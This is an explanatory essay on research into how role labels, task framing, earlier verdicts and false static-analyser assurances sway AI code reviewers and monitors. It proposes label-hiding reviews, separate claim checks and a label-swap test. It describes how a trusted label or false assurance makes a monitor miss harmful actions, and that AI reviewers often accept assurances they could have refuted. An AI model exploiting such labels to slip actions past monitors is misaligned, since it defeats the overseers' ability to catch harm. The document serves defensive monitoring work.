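In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. They kept each piece of code the same and changed only what the model read about it. Their main test set had 435 flawed C and C++ functions, along with their corrected versions. Another 2,212 flawed functions were in Java and Python.

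Each kind of context had two pairs of wordings, with one reassuring and one alarming wording in each pair. The table paraphrases one pair for each kind of context. Project Zero is a Google team that searches for unknown security flaws.

| What changed | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's reputation | A principal security engineer who used to work at Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer | 18.4% |
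| Framing of the task | Recognising safe code prevents needless delays | Missing a flaw can lead to a breach | 33.2% |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | 23.5% |

Shahriar and colleagues calculated susceptibility by taking the difference between the shares of flawed functions that a model flagged under the reassuring and alarming versions, and dividing it by the share it flagged with neutral wording. If a model flags 60 percent of flawed functions with neutral wording, 52 percent with the reassuring version and 64 percent with the alarming one, the gap is 12 percentage points and the susceptibility is 12/60, or 20 percent. The averages ignore the direction of the gap, so 18.4 percent doesn't mean that models missed that share of flaws because they trusted the author.

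The direction of the effect varied. All eight models flagged more flaws when the task's framing was alarming, but GPT 5.2 flagged 4.4 points more of the flawed C and C++ functions under the security engineer's name than under the junior developer's. It also flagged fewer when an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Mistral Small 3 did the same when given an explicit earlier verdict, but when told only that the code had passed or failed its security checks, it flagged more after a fail than after a pass, as expected.

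On the C and C++ functions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12 only under the junior developer's name and 15 only under the engineer's. These differences nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall gap of less than one point. Newer models may behave differently again. A team therefore can't assume that a trusted label will make its own monitor more lenient, or that a small average gap means the label has no effect.

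Comparing each label with neutral wording shows whether a gap in detection comes from extra trust or extra suspicion. For four of the models, the security engineer's name lowered detection by 7 to 17 points, while the junior developer's raised it by at most 7, so most of the gap came from trusting the engineer. The other pair of authors was a prolific contributor known for efficient code and a newcomer with a rejected contribution. For Mistral, most of the gap between these two came from suspicion of the newcomer.

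### More willing to flag, but no more accurate

Alarming context also made the models flag more of the corrected functions. Across models and contexts, each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. The models became more likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling flawed code from sound code. GPT 5.2 flagged nine flawed functions under the engineer's name that it had cleared under both the neutral wording and the junior developer's name, but it identified the real flaw in only two.

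This weakens the argument that the models are right to look more closely at a junior developer's code. A closer look should catch more real flaws without raising more false alarms about sound code.

Telling the monitor that every action comes from a suspicious newcomer would add too many false alarms to be a practical remedy. If 10 of a million daily actions are harmful, and the instruction raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, the monitor would catch one more harmful action every ten days and produce about 10,000 more false alarms a day.

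The test may exaggerate how much labels matter in infrastructure work. Half of the functions in the test were flawed, as were 49 to 55 percent of those the models flagged, so the models did little better than chance. Context has more influence when the evidence is hard to read. The author's reputation changed detection by about 17 points for flaws that require careful reasoning and by about 9 for those with a recognisable pattern. Deleting a live database is easier to recognise than a subtle coding error, so a label may matter less in that case, but nobody seems to have measured this.

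### Assurances get less checking than alarms

A role label often works as an assurance. A reviewer who is told "it's only the nightly backup" has a reason to stop looking. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how AI models treat assurances and alarms that the models could check for themselves.

Liu and Gao had models review C and C++ functions alongside notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were false, either describing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or reporting an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The study used 916 pairs of flawed and corrected functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone couldn't explain the difference.

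False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. In a replication on seven new models, four lost between 13 and 19 points, and the losses for the other three were not significant. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. For deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy on corrected functions from 67 to 79 percent, because the model went to the flagged operation and found the check that had been reported missing.

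deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms in its answers, but only 28 percent of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances. It could usually detect a false assurance but had not tried. Part of the difference may still be that proving a check is absent is harder than finding one that is present. There were exceptions too. One model disputed assurances more often than alarms, and another flagged so many functions that neither kind of note moved it much.

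These results qualify Shahriar and colleagues' finding about willingness to flag. If notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, false assurances and false alarms should have moved verdicts by similar amounts. In the replication, false assurances moved verdicts towards what they claimed by 11 points on average, while false alarms moved verdicts 6 points away from what they claimed.

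### Instructions and separate checks

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Liu and Gao tried rewording each assurance as a claim to verify, and accuracy on flawed functions with false assurances rose from 64 to 82 percent. But they had picked this wording as the best of four on the same functions. On new functions it raised accuracy only from 38 to 45 percent, which could have been chance. Printing the contradicting line of code next to the assurance didn't help.

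It worked better to have the model check the claims in a separate call before the review. In the first call, it compared each claim with the code and marked it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it reviewed the function with a list of the refuted claims. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54 to 66 percent when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent, which was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls.

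During development, showing the monitor the refuted claims raised accuracy by 13 points, while silently removing them raised it by 6. A monitor should therefore be told when a claim has failed its check. If an agent says it is running a scheduled backup but the scheduler has no such job, the mismatch is a reason for suspicion.

### Bots' changes often get refused

Some evidence seems to count against the idea that maintainers trust bots too much. In *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem*, Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 50,000 pull requests to Galaxy, a family of open-source projects for scientific computing. Maintainers merged 88.7 percent of the requests from people, 68.6 percent of those from Dependabot and 63.7 percent of those from other bots. If they trusted bots too much, one might expect them to merge bots' requests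 more often than people's.

But a merge rate doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the updates. Maintainers refuse bots' updates for reasons unrelated to security. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research on Greenkeeper, a similar bot, which found that developers merged only 32 percent of its requests. Some developers feared that an update would break their code, and others were tired of the notifications and ignored them. A developer who ignores a third of a bot's requests and merges the rest unread has roughly the same merge rate as one who reads every request and turns down a third.

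Merging can also happen without a reviewer. In the Galaxy data, after adjustment for other factors, the odds of a merge were about 150 times as high for requests set to merge automatically. Merge rates were nearly the same for requests that named a reviewer (86.8 percent) and those that didn't (86.3 percent).

Maintainers merged Dependabot's requests less often than people's requests overall, but more often than those from outside authors, of which they merged only 51 percent. The requests also differed in content, and nobody knows how many were harmful. To measure scrutiny, a researcher would need to submit the same change, with planted faults, under a bot's name and a person's, then record whether anyone opened it and how many of the faults reviewers found.

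### No direct test of infrastructure roles

The experiments on AI reviewers tested the effects of an author's reputation, the framing of a task, earlier verdicts and claims about code. None included an action attributed to a backup agent or a release bot. No direct test of infrastructure roles seems to have been published.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped labels between AI agents. Groups of agents answered difficult science questions and saw one another's votes. How readily an agent adopted a peer's vote depended on which model the peer was labeled as, even when the label was false. This shows that a label alone can change how one agent treats another, but the agents were working together, and none was monitoring the others for harm.

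It is reasonable to suspect that role labels sway reviewers, but the size of the effect is unknown, and for some AI models even the direction is uncertain. An organisation that wants to know how role labels affect its own monitor will have to test it.

### Judge the action before seeing the role

A reviewer who can't see a label can't be swayed by it. But a reviewer who never learns the role will misjudge ordinary work, since an unnamed account that reads every file on 40 servers looks like a thief. The role should therefore come second, as a set of claims to check:

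1. **Hide the label.** A program replaces the account's name with a random code and removes job titles, earlier verdicts and the agent's own explanation. It leaves the command, the files, the amount of data and the destination.
2. **Record a first verdict.** The reviewer writes down what the action does, what harm it could cause and what would have to be true for it to be harmless.
3. **Check the role's claims.** A second person, or a separate call to an AI model, compares each claim with records that the agent can't alter, and marks it as confirmed, contradicted or undecided.
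4. **Decide.** The reviewer sees all the checked claims. She may withdraw a flag only by naming the confirmed claims that explain the action, and may add a flag if a claim has failed.

For example, a backup account might send the personnel folder to an address nobody has used before. The reviewer, who doesn't see the role label, flags an account copying confidential files to an unknown address. The checker then confirms that the account belongs to the backup program and that the nightly job includes the personnel folder. No change request mentions the new address, so whether the account was allowed to send files there remains undecided. The two confirmed claims explain why the account read the files but not why it sent them to that address, so the flag stays.

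Hiding the label never fully conceals the role. A folder called "nightly-backup" or a start time of 2 a.m. may reveal it, and removing every such clue would also remove evidence. The procedure also takes longer than an ordinary review, so a team with a limited review budget might use it only for actions that could do serious damage.

The evidence is stronger for the separate check than for the first verdict. In Liu and Gao's development tests, having the model judge the code before it saw the notes raised accuracy with false assurances by 5 points, compared with 13 for the separate check alone and 6 for the two combined. They told the model to keep its first verdict unless a note it had confirmed gave it a reason to change, so a mistaken "safe" may have persisted. This is why the fourth step lets the reviewer add a flag as well as withdraw one. For an AI monitor, a team could start with the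 separate check and add the label-free verdict only if its own tests show a benefit.

### A label-swap test

A label-swap test checks whether a monitor's verdict on the same action changes when the role label changes. Suppose a team prepares records of 200 harmful actions, such as uploading a signing key to an outside address. An AI monitor judges each action twice in separate sessions, once attributed to a new contractor's account and once to the backup agent. It flags 150 under the contractor's label and 120 under the backup agent's.

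| | Flagged under the backup label | Missed under the backup label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged under the contractor label** | 114 | 36 | 150 |
| **Missed under the contractor label** | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The monitor gave the same verdict under both labels for 158 actions, which reveal nothing about which label it treats more leniently. McNemar's test uses only the other 42. If *b* is the number of actions flagged only under the first label and *c* the number flagged only under the second, the statistic is:

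(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (36 − 6)² / (36 + 6) = 900 / 42 ≈ 21.4

If neither label made the monitor more lenient, the 42 actions should split about evenly. A statistic above 3.84 would then occur less than about 5 percent of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 about three times in a million. The team can therefore be confident that this monitor is more lenient towards the backup label on actions like these.

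Detection fell by 15 percentage points, from 75 to 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 21 points. The statistic doesn't measure the size of this drop. A third run with no label would show whether the backup agent label lowers detection or the contractor label raises it.

The statistic can be low even when the label changes many verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the monitor had flagged 20 actions only under one label and 20 others only under the other, the statistic would be zero even though 40 verdicts had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's changes nearly cancelled out in this way. Some verdicts also change from one run to the next for no clear reason, and the team can estimate how many by running the test twice with the same label.

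The team also needs to test harmless actions. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 50 of 200 harmless actions under the contractor's label and 20 under the backup agent's. False alarms then fall by 15 percentage points, just as detection does, so the backup label has made the monitor less likely to flag any action, harmful or harmless. The team might accept that trade to reduce its workload, although an adversary who can use the backup account would benefit from it. If false alarms fell only from 22 to 20, the label would greatly reduce detection while saving the team almost no work.

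The test is fair only if the right verdict is the same under both labels, which rules out actions such as reading every file on a server. The actions should also be varied, because 200 near-copies of one upload would test little more than a single upload would.

Testing people takes more care, because a reviewer who sees the same action twice will probably remember it. The team can give each action to two reviewers and toss a coin to decide who sees which label. It should also spread the harmful actions thinly through several weeks of ordinary work, because reviewers who find harm in every second case will start to expect it and will probably miss less than they normally do.

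If the test reveals a bias, the team can hide the label or add a separate check, then repeat the test on actions that it didn't use to choose the remedy. When Liu and Gao retested their most promising instruction this way, the gain fell from 18 points to 7.
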